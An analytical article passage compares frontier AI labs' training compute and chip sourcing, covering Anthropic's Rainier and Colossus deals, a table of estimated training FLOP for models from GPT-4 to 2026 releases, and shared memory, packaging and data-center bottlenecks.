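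An unnamed source told Semafor that Rainier extended over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, so the total overstates what one run could easily use. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said the company might use all of the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as a single system, according to *Amazon’s Constellation of Compute*. SemiAnalysis expected Amazon's largest campus to have just under a million Trainium2 chips once it was finished.

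Anthropic has since come to depend on Nvidia's chips too. It rents Colossus, the Memphis cluster xAI built for Grok 3, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) takes the figures from a SpaceX filing). That is almost $8 per GPU-hour, more than three times the going rate for an H100. Either Anthropic paid extra to get a working site immediately, or the price includes more hardware. InterCapital describes the contract as also covering Colossus 2, while Augment mentions only the first site.

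Anthropic's other 2026 deals give it up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from AWS and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs starting in 2027. Forkast also reports a contract for 133 megawatts of Vera Rubin hardware in Norway. A delay to Vera Rubin would therefore affect Anthropic somewhat, but far less than it would affect a lab with no other supplier.

### Who moved first?

| Model | Release | Main training chips | Estimated FLOP |
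|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A100 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | TPU v4 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3 405B | July 2024 | H100 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | H100 | 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | not published | 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | H100 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | TPU v5p | no estimate |
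| Claude Fable 5.0 | 2026 | not published | 3 × 10^26 (Nesov's guess) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Blackwell | 3.9 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 (announcement) | not published | no estimate |

These are all outside estimates except for Llama 3 405B, for which Meta published the parameter count and the exact number of training tokens, 15.6 trillion. The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on its cost. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not in the 10^26 FLOP class. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $20 to $50 million buys 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4 used.

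In one case, Google did a larger training run before Nvidia's customers did. Gemini Ultra probably passed GPT-4's training compute seven months before Llama 3 405B did and more than a year before GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. But it used only about twice as much compute as GPT-4, and labs using H100s were the first to pass 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic scaled up its training runs later than OpenAI and xAI. In February 2025 it was still training at about the scale of GPT-4, while the other two had just released models trained at roughly ten times that scale. Anthropic said then that its future models would be much bigger, and they did grow. But access to three kinds of chip had not put it ahead in the size of its training runs.

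Timing differed just as much among Nvidia's own customers. xAI and OpenAI released their first models above 10^26 FLOP in the same month, as one would expect if H100 supply determined the timing. But Meta bought a similar number of H100s and had working Blackwell racks by 2026, and its Muse Spark Open model still probably took less compute to pretrain than Llama 3 405B.

It is harder to tell whether training runs grew more smoothly at the labs using other chips. Each of Anthropic's runs is 3 to 5 times the size of the one before, if we use the middle of the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Nesov's guesses for the Opus 4 models, Fable 5.0 and the model Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027. OpenAI's last two increases were 12-fold and 3.3-fold. Anthropic's growth looks more even, but three of its four sizes are guesses, and Nesov recently had to cut one of them to a quarter of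 its earlier value.

Benchmark scores don't show a smoother path either. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the author still adds to, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup came later because it was later to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Rainier opened at about the time of Anthropic's speedup and may have contributed. OpenAI's speedup came before anyone had Blackwell racks, so Blackwell can't explain it.

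### Shared suppliers and secret numbers

The labs in this comparison use different chips, but they aren't fully independent of one another. Google's Ironwood chip has two processor dies and 192 gigabytes of HBM3E memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*. It therefore needs much the same scarce memory and packaging as Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. When TSMC's packaging lines are full, Google's and Nvidia's customers both wait, so the fact that their training runs grow at the same time doesn't prove that chips are unimportant to the timing.

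Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips also increasingly compete for the same limited supply of memory and packaging. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI counts these as 2 million H100-equivalents, about half the Blackwell figure implied by Nvidia's sales at that time.

Data center construction could be another common cause. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus in August 2024. If all the labs are competing for the same builders and power connections, their training runs will tend to grow at similar rates whichever chips they install.

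According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. A lab that gets more from each FLOP can stay competitive with smaller runs, so Anthropic's small runs don't necessarily mean that it lacked chips.

The largest gap in the evidence is how much compute Google uses for training. McCandlish acknowledged that labs keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and Google has given no total for any recent Gemini. It described Gemini 2.5 as trained on several v5p pods, which could mean two or twenty. Over 100 days, two pods would give 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-4 used, and twenty would give 2.8 × 10^26. The higher figure would mean that Google matched GPT-4.5's training compute within a month of that model's release, without using Nvidia's chips.
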